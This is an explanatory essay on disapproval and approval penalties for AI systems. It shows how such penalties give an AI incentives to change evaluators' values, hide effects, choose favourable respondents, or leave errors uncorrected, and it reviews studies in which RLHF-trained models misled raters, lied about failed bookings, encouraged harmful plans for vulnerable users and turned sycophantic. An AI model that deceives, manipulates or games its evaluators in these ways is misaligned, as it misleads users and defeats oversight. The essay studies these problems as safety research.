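# Incentives for AI to manipulate the humans whose approval it is scored on

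## What is a disapproval penalty, and why give one to an AI?

A disapproval penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI system's score that grows with the number of people who disapprove of what the system does. The score is the number the system is trained or programmed to increase, such as points in a game or user ratings. Designers consider such penalties because a system that is very good at one task can do a lot of damage while completing it, and people's objections seem like a decent warning of damage. But objections depend on what people value, what they know, and which people are asked. An AI that deals with people may be able to change all three without behaving any better.

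### Harms that nobody can list

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that a powerful AI told to filter the spam from an email account could satisfy the instruction by shutting down the entire internet. Similarly, an AI told to "cure this person's cancer" could satisfy the instruction by killing the patient. Exceptions such as "don't kill anyone" and "don't imprison anyone" are hard to list in full, because a more capable system has more ways of reaching its goal. The list has to keep growing, and nobody can tell when it is complete. In practice, engineers often extend such lists after the fact. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model compares each newly proposed penalty with the existing ones and admits it only if it targets clearly different behaviour.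 This seems sensible, but it mostly catches tricks that somebody has already seen.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* observes that an agent that had learned people's preferences perfectly would need no penalty. It would just be doing what they want. Penalties are for the ordinary case, where the stated goal leaves out most of what people care about.

Armstrong and Levinstein stop listing harms and penalise change as such. Their general form is

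*score = u − μR*

Here *u* measures success at the task, such as how much spam the AI catches, *R* measures how much the AI alters the world, and *μ* sets how heavily *R* counts against *u*. To calculate *R*, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world they would expect if the AI were switched on with the one they would expect if it never were. One version tracks a huge number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and sets *R* to the largest difference the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that was taking over the world would be very unlikely to leave them all unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein also cap *u* so that no gain on the task can outweigh an enormous penalty.

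Choosing *μ* is hard. One could start with a *μ* so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might stay inactive through a million small reductions and then, at the next one, skip useful behaviour and act dangerously. There may even be no safe setting, because the mere news that the AI had done something could change the world a lot.

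They also concede that low impact isn't quite what anyone wants. People want low *negative* impact, and *R* has no way to tell a cure from a plague if both change the world equally. This is where disapproval comes in. People can't write down every harm beforehand, but they recognise many harms when they meet them. So let *D* be the share of people who disapprove, a number between 0 and 1, and put it in the place of *R*:

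*score = u − μD*

Suppose a town of 10,000 adults gives an AI the job of cutting the cost of its water supply, and *u* runs from 0 (no saving) to 1 (the largest saving possible). The AI could repair the leaking mains, which saves a moderate amount and annoys the 10% of residents whose streets it digs up. Or it could switch from the town's wells to a nearby river. River water is much cheaper, but it corrodes the old pipes and puts lead into some homes' water, and 70% of residents object. The AI could also do nothing, and we assume for now that nobody would mind.

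| Plan | *u* | *D* | Score at *μ* = 0.5 | Score at *μ* = 2 | Score at *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the mains | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Switch to the river | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 | −0.5 | −2.6 |

With *μ* at 0.5, the AI chooses the river. At 2 it chooses the repairs, and at 5 it does nothing. The useful range runs from about 0.83 to 4, but it looks comfortably wide only because the numbers in this example are invented.

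Two features of *D* matter later. First, *D* can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed *μ*, and a plan with a large enough *u* could outweigh the objections of the entire town unless the designers cap *u*. Second, *D* depends only on how many people object, so seven thousand people who find the water slightly cloudy add as much to the penalty as seven thousand who fear for their children's health.

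An alternative to a penalty is to block unacceptable actions outright. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives a reason to do so, which is that larger rewards later on can compensate for a penalty, while a blocked action stays blocked. The paper also gives a drawback, which is that people then have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. That is close to having to list every unacceptable action, which nobody could do.

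### Who has proposed it

There doesn't seem to be a standard version of this penalty. The closest explicit proposal is in *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a forum post in which another writer expands a comment by Kulveit on corrigibility, roughly the property of an AI that lets people correct it. The post suggests training a model to imitate people approving and disapproving of the AI's actions, then penalising the AI whenever the model predicts that people would disapprove of its plan. The model would be an *evaluator*, meaning a person, or a model standing in for a person, whose approval or disapproval enters the score. The post gives this idea a sentence or two in a long list of safeguards, and the writer cautions that it may not represent Kulveit's views. It gives no formula and doesn't specify how many people should count or what they should know.

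Most research on impact penalties concerns measures other than human disapproval. *Impact Regularization*, by Turner and Multicore, singles out two approaches, neither of which involves anyone's opinion. One penalizes an AI for losing its ability to reach many different states of the world, and the other for gaining or losing the ability to achieve various side goals. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) finds the early results promising for some side effects, but the main design problems still unsolved.

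Working methods similar to the disapproval penalty already exist. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated over 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventure games to mark which actions were immoral and how badly. In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so the games' scores were a poor guide to moral conduct. The researchers then combined a game-playing agent with a language model trained to judge everyday moral situations, and steered the agent away from actions that the model flagged. Immoral behaviour fell substantially, while progress through the games stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but the moral judge was a fixed model whose standards the agent could not alter by anything it did in the game, so the experiment left out the harder case of an agent that can influence its judge.

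*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents whose shared standard of disapproval shifted as they learned. The agents could punish one another with a zapping beam, and every agent could see every punishment. Each one learned to predict what the group would disapprove of, and had a built-in motive to punish the same things. Groups of these agents developed norms that helped them cooperate. But the norms grew out of chance patterns in early play, which the agents then amplified, so the agents' own behavior partly shaped the standard each one learned.

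According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a key function of expressing disapproval is to signal to bystanders what the norm is. If that's right, residents who hear their neighbours complain will adjust their own verdicts, so the 10,000 verdicts counted in *D* are not independent.

### Agents that maximise approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went further in 2014 and proposed an agent with no goal besides approval. In his essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, a human named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, perhaps for a few hours with help from assistants and powerful computers. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh doesn't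 have to give any.

Christiano argues that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully", and this is his main safety reason for preferring them to agents with a well-chosen goal. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and rates Arthur's proposals superficially. Arthur's work becomes half-hearted, and Hugh notices and fixes the problem. An agent with a fixed goal that its designers got slightly wrong would have a motive to hide the error from its users, because it achieves that goal better if nobody corrects it. Arthur has no such motive, because if Hugh would approve of a redesign, helping with it is the highest-rated action.

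The argument is fairly convincing for a lazy overseer. It is weaker for an overseer who makes predictable mistakes, since a search for the highest rating will also find actions that Hugh overrates. Christiano recognised that Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take that action. Christiano's answer was to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, so that it never looks for errors in the ratings. He said that probably the most important follow-up question was whether anyone can build an intelligent agent that way without goal-directed behaviour returning.

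Avoiding disapproval is a much weaker requirement than maximising approval. The waterworks AI is still scored on its own task, and people's opinions can only lower that score. A plan that leaves the whole town indifferent loses no points, whereas Arthur would pass over such a plan for any that Hugh liked better. The evaluators' job is also simpler, because they need to spot what is wrong with a plan, which is often easier than telling a good plan from the best one.

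The penalty can't work alone. Without *u*, an AI that does nothing gets a perfect score as long as nobody minds its idleness. *RLVP* (2026) reports a version of this "inaction trap" in training runs, where a penalty with no reward for the outcome drove task success to zero on every random seed. Those penalties were for actions that a machine can check, such as destructive commands, whereas townspeople might well complain about an idle waterworks, though their complaints would be a weak substitute for giving the AI a task.

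An approval score behaves much like a disapproval penalty if it is very low for disasters and only slightly reduced for excessive caution. Christiano recommends this kind of scoring in an example where Arthur, an AI, is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh, who rates its actions, knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gave the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing would have an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur would cross.

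Both designs also need the principle that the AI should avoid actions whose effects people cannot understand. A resident who can't follow a plan has little to object to, so an obscure plan can do harm while *D* stays low. Similarly, Christiano suggests that the overseer might approve only changes to the agent's inner workings that stay comprehensible.

The nearest thing in everyday use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, is trained to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people preferred. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model does the scoring, no human needs to see most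 of these answers. RLHF is closer to Arthur than to the waterworks, but one large difference is that RLHF learns from the choices raters actually made, often quickly, while Arthur works from what Hugh would conclude on reflection.

### Incentive, influence and manipulation

These terms are easy to run together, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

An *incentive* is a feature of the scoring rule. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward during training. They also describe a test that uses a diagram of what affects what. The system has an incentive to control a quantity if a path runs from its actions, through that quantity, to its score. In the town, the AI's actions affect what residents believe about their water, those beliefs affect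 how many residents disapprove, and the number who disapprove affects the score. This path exists once someone writes the formula, before anyone trains an AI on it. At *μ* = 2, every thousand residents who stop disapproving add 0.2 to the score, regardless of why they stopped.

None of this requires intent. Carroll and colleagues treat intent separately, and say a system has it if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible explanation they mention for chatbots' confident tone is that authoritative language fools raters into approving wrong answers. If so, training could produce the tone without any plan to fool anyone. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) largely agrees on the source of the incentive, placing it in the character that a designer gives the system.

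An incentive to manipulate people doesn't guarantee that a system will do so. The system may have too little training data or ability to act on the incentive, and it gains little by trying if it can barely affect people. Longer horizons increase the risk, because a recommender can't get a user addicted in a single step but might over many. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive to manipulate people, for instance when a language model imitates manipulative passages in its training text.

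*Influence* is any effect, good or bad, that the AI has on evaluators' standards or beliefs. *Standards* are what a person values, and beliefs are what they think is true. A resident who learns that river water corrodes pipes has changed a belief, while one who comes to care less about the river's fish has changed a standard. Almost any AI in contact with people will influence them, as Carroll and colleagues note, and a system that chooses maths exercises for students would be useless if it didn't. A ban on all influence would therefore prohibit useful influence as well.

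*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and that they would object to if they understood it. Definitions vary. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes secrecy, describing an AI that covertly steers a user toward an objective hidden from them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, because they class influence that people know about as persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

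Manipulation doesn't require lying either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you true stories about recent crashes. This is manipulation because the stories work on your fear and bypass your judgement of the actual risk. Asking whether people would object if they understood how they were being influenced also avoids the need for another list, of harmful ways to change someone's mind. But someone then has to work out what people would think of an influence they haven't noticed.

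## How can an agent reduce disapproval without behaving better?

Manipulation is only one way for an AI to lower a disapproval penalty. The others are easier to find with the penalty written out person by person. Let *G* be the group of people who give a verdict, and *n* the number of people in it. Person *i* has standards *sᵢ* and beliefs *bᵢ* about what the AI is doing. Let *D(sᵢ, bᵢ)* be 1 if that person disapproves and 0 otherwise. The share who disapprove is then

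*d = (1/n) Σ D(sᵢ, bᵢ)*, summed over everyone in *G*

The real effects of the AI's plan affect this formula only through *bᵢ*, because people can object only to what they know or suspect. If the AI makes its plan less harmful, *d* falls once people hear about the improvement, but it would fall just as far if they heard about an improvement that never happened.

An AI has three ways to lower the penalty for a plan without making the plan less harmful. It can change what people approve of (*sᵢ*), hide the plan's effects (*bᵢ*), or choose which people give a verdict and which facts each of them sees (*G*, sometimes together with *bᵢ*). One act can do several of these at once. For example, an advertising campaign might both mislead people and change what they care about.

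### Six plans for the water supply

Take the same town of 10,000 adults. Let *V* be the AI's saving, now in points out of 20, and let the designers use the rule

*score = V − 20d*

This is Armstrong and Levinstein's general form, with a weight of 20 and disapproval in place of impact. Each percentage point of disapproval lowers the AI's score by 0.2 points. The AI has six plans, and in three of them it drains a wetland outside the town while avoiding the town's honest opinion of the drainage. All the figures are invented.

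| Plan | *V* | *d* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Careful plan | 10 | 5% | 9 |
| 2. Drain a wetland openly | 16 | 80% | 0 |
| 3. Drain it after a campaign that changes residents' values | 15 | 20% | 11 |
| 4. Drain it out of sight | 15 | 10% | 13 |
| 5. Drain it and ask only those who gain | 15 | 15% | 12 |
| 6. Install water meters, which people dislike in prospect | 18 | 70% | 4 |

If the AI could choose only among the careful plan, the open drainage and the meters, the careful plan would win with 9 points, so the penalty would protect the wetland. The town would miss out on the meters, which save the most money, but that loss comes from listening to people's first reactions and has nothing to do with influence.

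With all six plans available, the AI drains the wetland out of sight, and the careful plan ranks fourth. Plans 3 to 5 each save one point less than draining the wetland openly, but remove 12 to 14 points of penalty. Now suppose that someone described these three plans to a fair cross-section of residents who knew all the facts and whom the AI had not influenced. 85% of them would disapprove, and each plan would score −2, which is worse than doing nothing. The figure is above 80% because, we can suppose, a few residents who could live without the wetland would still object to the campaign, the concealment or the rigged survey.

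Raising the weight works in the town only because 10% of the residents object even to the hidden drainage. The careful plan then beats all the others at any weight between 100 and 200, and above 200 the AI does nothing. If the AI hid the drainage slightly better, so that only 5% objected, the hidden drainage would beat the careful plan by 5 points at every weight. A higher weight also gives the AI more reason to hide the drainage better, because reducing objections from 10% to 5% gains it 1 point at a weight of 20 and 5 points at a weight of 100.

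*Low impact agency (2023)*, a review of work on impact penalties, suggests that an agent perhaps shouldn't take actions that are off the "efficient frontier", meaning actions for which some alternative achieves more with no more impact, or as much with less. If we use disapproval in place of impact, this would be a good filter as long as *d* were accurate. Every wetland plan would fail it, because the meters save more money and offend fewer people. But the AI lowers *d* by hiding the drainage, and the hidden drainage then passes because no other plan saves as much with so few objections.

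The impact penalty *R* counts any change to the world, so it doesn't have this weakness in the same form. A campaign that altered the values of thousands of people would increase *R*, and residents' ignorance of a drained wetland would not reduce it. Replacing *R* with disapproval makes the penalty depend on something the AI can alter fairly easily.

### Changing what people approve of

The campaign in plan 3 needn't contain any false statements. The AI could run advertisements for years that lead residents to value low bills and see marsh birds as trivial. Even residents who knew exactly what had happened to the wetland would then sincerely not mind.

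*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this reward function tampering. A reward function is the rule that turns what happens into a number for the agent to maximise, and the paper counts improper influence on the human feedback that trains it as tampering. In the paper's simple example, an agent moves around a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on them. The agent earns the most by making both kinds of object worth +1 and then collecting everything. In plan 3, the residents' values correspond to those two squares.

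Everitt and colleagues caution that a path in a diagram of what affects what shows only that an incentive is possible. A path from the AI's actions, through residents' values, to the score means that changing those values could raise the score, but whether it does depends on the numbers. In the town, changing them raises the score for draining the wetland from 0 to 11.

How could anyone tell that an algorithm is exploiting this route, when its actions might have other purposes? *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems (2021)* proposes a comparison. One takes what the algorithm actually learned to do and compares it with what the same learning process would have produced in a world where its actions had no effect on users' later preferences. If the choices differ, the algorithm exploits its influence. (A simulated recommender did learn to polarise its users, according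 to the survey *Causal Machine Learning (2022)*.)

Suppose the town's AI has only the first three plans. It runs the campaign and scores 11. If nothing the AI did could change anyone's values, the campaign would still subtract a point, 80% of residents would still object, and the score would be −1. The AI would then choose the careful plan, so the campaign counts as exploitation. This test is useful, but it doesn't separate good influence from bad.

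*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift (2020)* points out that the problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback, because a system can do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Systems that learn each user's preferences separately may be especially good at this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences (2026)* argues for building such systems, but warns that they might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system's objective ends up looking like the user's own wish. In the town, a personalised campaign would probably take less effort than a general one, because the AI could use whichever argument worked on each resident.

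### Hiding what happens

Under Plan 4, the residents care about the wetland as much as ever, but the AI lays its pipes underground and fences off the site, and few people find out.

Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call tampering with the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent can see only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. Standing on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, as if the agent had stuck a small picture on its camera. The agent earns the most by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area. If the agent and the reward function rely on the same camera, this behaviour has a natural limit, because the fakes also block the agent's view, which it may need to find its way. That limit doesn't apply in the town, because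 the AI reads its own gauges while the residents rely on what they see and hear.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent installs programs and can add an instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. Suppose the evaluator deducts 5 points for a visible failure and 5 + *r* for a concealed one, where *r* measures how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. Hiding errors then looks better than showing them if the evaluator thinks the probability that a blank log conceals a failure is below 5/(5 + *r*). If *r* is 5, the evaluator considers a concealed failure twice as bad as a visible one, but hiding errors still looks better unless the evaluator believes at least half of blank logs conceal failures. Below that threshold, RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors. The paper calls the result "deceptive inflation".

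An AI can gain approval by hiding information even if it never lies and the residents aren't gullible. Suppose residents think the wetland has a 30% chance of recovering from drainage, and object to the plan unless the chance is at least 50%. With no further evidence, they always object. With a perfectly accurate study, they would accept the plan 30% of the time. The AI instead commissions a weaker study, which reports "recovery" in every case where the wetland would recover and in three-sevenths of the cases where it wouldn't. This study reports "recovery" 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases. Residents who know exactly how the study works and reason perfectly therefore put the chance of recovery at 50% after a favourable report, and accept the plan. By choosing what residents find out, the AI gets their consent twice as often as it would with the accurate study.

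The AI can score higher still by saying nothing. Suppose a dry summer coincides with the drainage and most residents blame the weather, so only 10% object. The AI uses no resources on concealment, so it keeps all 16 points of savings and scores 14, more than under any of the six plans. One accurate notice on the town website would bring disapproval back to 80% and the score down to 0. The scoring rule therefore gives the AI an incentive to leave the misunderstanding in place, even though the AI didn't create it.

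Philosophers disagree about whether to call this deception. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that deceptive omissions, such as half-truths, can be just as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists a related dispute over whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or can also consist of keeping people from acquiring true ones. An AI that merely fails to correct a mistake does even less than that, so a ban on deception might not cover it, depending on how the designers define the word.

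The same incentive gives the AI a reason to correct only the mistakes that hurt its approval. It gains by immediately refuting a false rumour that the water from the wetland is poisonous, but also by keeping quiet about a false rumour that the wetland will refill by spring. Everything it tells people is true and even helpful, but the mistakes it leaves uncorrected all favour its plan.

### Choosing who answers

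In Plan 5, the AI surveys the people who gain from the drainage, such as farmers who will get new fields and firms with large water bills. Only 15% of them object, although the AI has changed nobody's mind.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes a similar possibility for a recommender whose designers measure how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender could improve on this measure by making better predictions, or by changing which users it has so that the remaining ones are easier to predict. The town's AI could likewise reduce the disapproval recorded in the survey, without tampering with it, if its plans drove enough unhappy residents to move away.

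This route falls outside the definition of manipulation, which covers influence on people's standards or beliefs. The farmers may know everything about the wetland and sincerely not mind losing it. A rule against manipulating evaluators would not prohibit plan 5, and any check that each verdict was sincere and well informed would not catch it. The AI can also combine selection with concealment by showing each group only the part of the plan that group will like. It can show farmers a map of the new fields, show households their lower bills, and tell the birdwatching club nothing.

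### A fine for losing the majority

Under *V − 20d*, persuading any one resident is worth the same small amount. Designers might prefer a rule that ignores small changes in opinion, such as a 20-point penalty if more than half of the people who answer disapprove.

| Plan | *d* | Score with *V − 20d* | Score with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Careful plan | 5% | 9 | 10 |
| 2. Open drainage | 80% | 0 | −4 |
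| 3. Campaign | 20% | 11 | 15 |
| 4. Out of sight | 10% | 13 | 15 |
| 5. Ask only those who gain | 15% | 12 | 15 |
| 6. Water meters | 70% | 4 | −2 |

The fine makes matters worse here. Plans 3 to 5 now tie at 15, 5 points above the careful plan. They also reduce disapproval far more than necessary, because the AI only has to bring it down to half to avoid the fine. To do that, it has to win over 3,000 of the 8,000 residents who object to the open drainage. Before any deduction for persuading them, it would then score 16, well above the careful plan. With the proportional penalty, the same partial campaign would score only 6, and the careful plan would still score higher.

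So a campaign that isn't worth running under the proportional penalty can be well worth running under the fine. The AI would also target the residents who are easiest to persuade and could ignore the committed objectors, who may know the wetland best. The incentive is strongest when opinion is closely divided. If 52% of residents object to a plan, changing the minds of 200 people is worth 20 points with the fine and 0.4 points without it.

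One advantage of the fine is that an AI able to win over only 1,000 of the 8,000 objectors would gain nothing by doing so, whereas under the proportional penalty it would gain 2 points. Designers who were confident that their system had little influence might therefore reasonably choose the fine. I expect the advantage to be smaller in practice, though, because an AI that is unsure of the final count gains a little from anything that makes a hostile majority less likely.

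### When standards change during the task

Each of the six plans received a single verdict, but many AI systems deal with the same people repeatedly, and those people's standards shift over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that rates each step. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of the ratings over some number of steps *H*, called the horizon. A DR-MDP makes two changes:

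- It adds a set Θ of states that the *person* can be in, and each state θ has its own reward function. *R_θ(s, a, s′)* is the rating that a person in state θ gives when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and the world moves to *s′*.
- Its transition function is *T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*, so the agent's action can change the person as well as the world.

The person's state includes anything that affects their ratings, such as beliefs, moods and values. The model therefore merges standards and beliefs, which the formula for *d* kept apart. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change in someone's reward function, but point out that current methods for learning rewards from people don't separate the two. The model also has only one person, so the AI can't choose whom to ask. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to groups.

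Because the same step can get different ratings from different states of the same person, someone has to decide which ratings count. One option is *real-time reward*, which rates each step by the person's state at that step:

*U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)*, summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to this, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

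In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. His ratings are as follows:

| Bob's current state | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Over one step, the agent earns −100 for influencing him and 10 for leaving him alone. The totals are 0 and 20 over two steps, and 100 and 30 over three. Each further step adds 90 to the advantage of influencing him. Real-time reward therefore favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist over any horizon longer than two steps. By his original standards, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300.

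Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the person has two possible states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can get a higher average reward after the change than the best average it can get without it, real-time reward creates an incentive to cause the change once the horizon is long enough. The initial loss occurs once, while the gain continues for as long as the AI operates.

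The same thing can happen in the town. Suppose residents give a verdict every year and the campaign takes a year to work. With the campaign, the AI scores −1 in the first year and 11 in each later year, compared with 9 every year for the careful plan. The total scores are equal after six years, and the campaign's total is higher from the seventh year on.

Shortening the horizon would remove this incentive, but it can leave or create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a higher rating immediately but disillusions users later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it.

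A defender of real-time reward could reply that if influenced Bob really gets 100 from each step, the AI ought to influence him. This assumes that ratings can be added up across time and compared between Bob's different selves, and both assumptions are controversial. If natural Bob objected more strongly, in proportion to how long the influence would last, influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two would keep outbidding each other. These objections don't prove that real-time reward is wrong, but its defenders need to explain why the ratings are comparable.

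Carroll and colleagues also apply the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100 while tired and +100 once she has more energy. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would want the AI to nudge Diana, though some would find it paternalistic. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a designer who wants the AI to treat them differently has to decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

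## Do systems trained on human approval manipulate their evaluators?

Some systems trained on human approval have manipulated their evaluators in experiments. Language models trained on people's ratings, or on imitations of those ratings, got better at winning approval for wrong answers and bad advice. The best evidence is of systems hiding what happens from their evaluators. There is much less evidence of systems changing what people value, and almost none of systems choosing who evaluates them.

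If a model starts misleading people after researchers train it on approval, the training is the likely cause. An experiment in which a finished model successfully manipulates someone on instruction shows that the model has the ability, but not whether training on an approval score would have led it to manipulate people. The large experiments of 2026 mostly instruct or tempt finished models.

### Wrong answers that look right

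In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test with real people. They chose two tasks whose answers they could check. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of unit tests (inputs with known correct outputs).

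The researchers then trained each model on a stand-in for human approval. For the questions, they separately tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests. People in a pilot study had likewise checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, and the correlation between this reward and human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

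Human evaluators judged the model's answers without knowing whether each came from before or after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
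|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same problems. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. For programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the top row, evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing at random.

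The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training on human approval, but after training it made up more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and incorrect programs could pass all of them. This behavior fits the definition of manipulation given earlier.

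It seems unlikely that the evaluators were simply careless or that a few of them were unusually gullible. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In each of the three cases, at least 71% of the evaluators made more errors after the model's training than before. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did get better at the tasks, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from the gap between approval and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

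The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits were tight. Evaluators given a few hours would probably have caught more errors. But people who rate chatbots online often spend about a minute doing so, and a resident reading a notice about the town's water is unlikely to spend much longer.

### Users who reward bad advice

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about who would judge them, but a chatbot rated by its own users often has a lot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. They collected conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each. They then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the liked ones and fewer like the disliked ones,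 and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. This resembles the installer in the previous section that discarded error messages, except that the chatbot had no special command for hiding the error and instead lied about it.

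In a second setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist and wanted support for harmful plans, such as returning to drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage these plans. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the drawbacks when users were considering something harmful. These changes took only a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

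It would be unrealistic for every user to reward encouragement to take drugs, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made most users sensible and only a small share gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from what they told it about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Sensible users would have marked it down for bad advice and gullible users marked it down for good advice, so it could get the highest score only by treating the two groups differently.

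In the town, 2% would be 200 adults. If an inspector read the AI's conversations with 100 randomly chosen adults, the sample would include two of the 200 on average, and about 13% of such samples would include none.

No real person gave a rating, which is the obvious weakness. Williams and colleagues wrote the gullibility into the simulated users, and they concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter if a small minority of real users rates chatbots this way, which seems plausible. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about who will rate it, but it can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

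Real users did help produce a milder case. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

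The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its shorter statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training.

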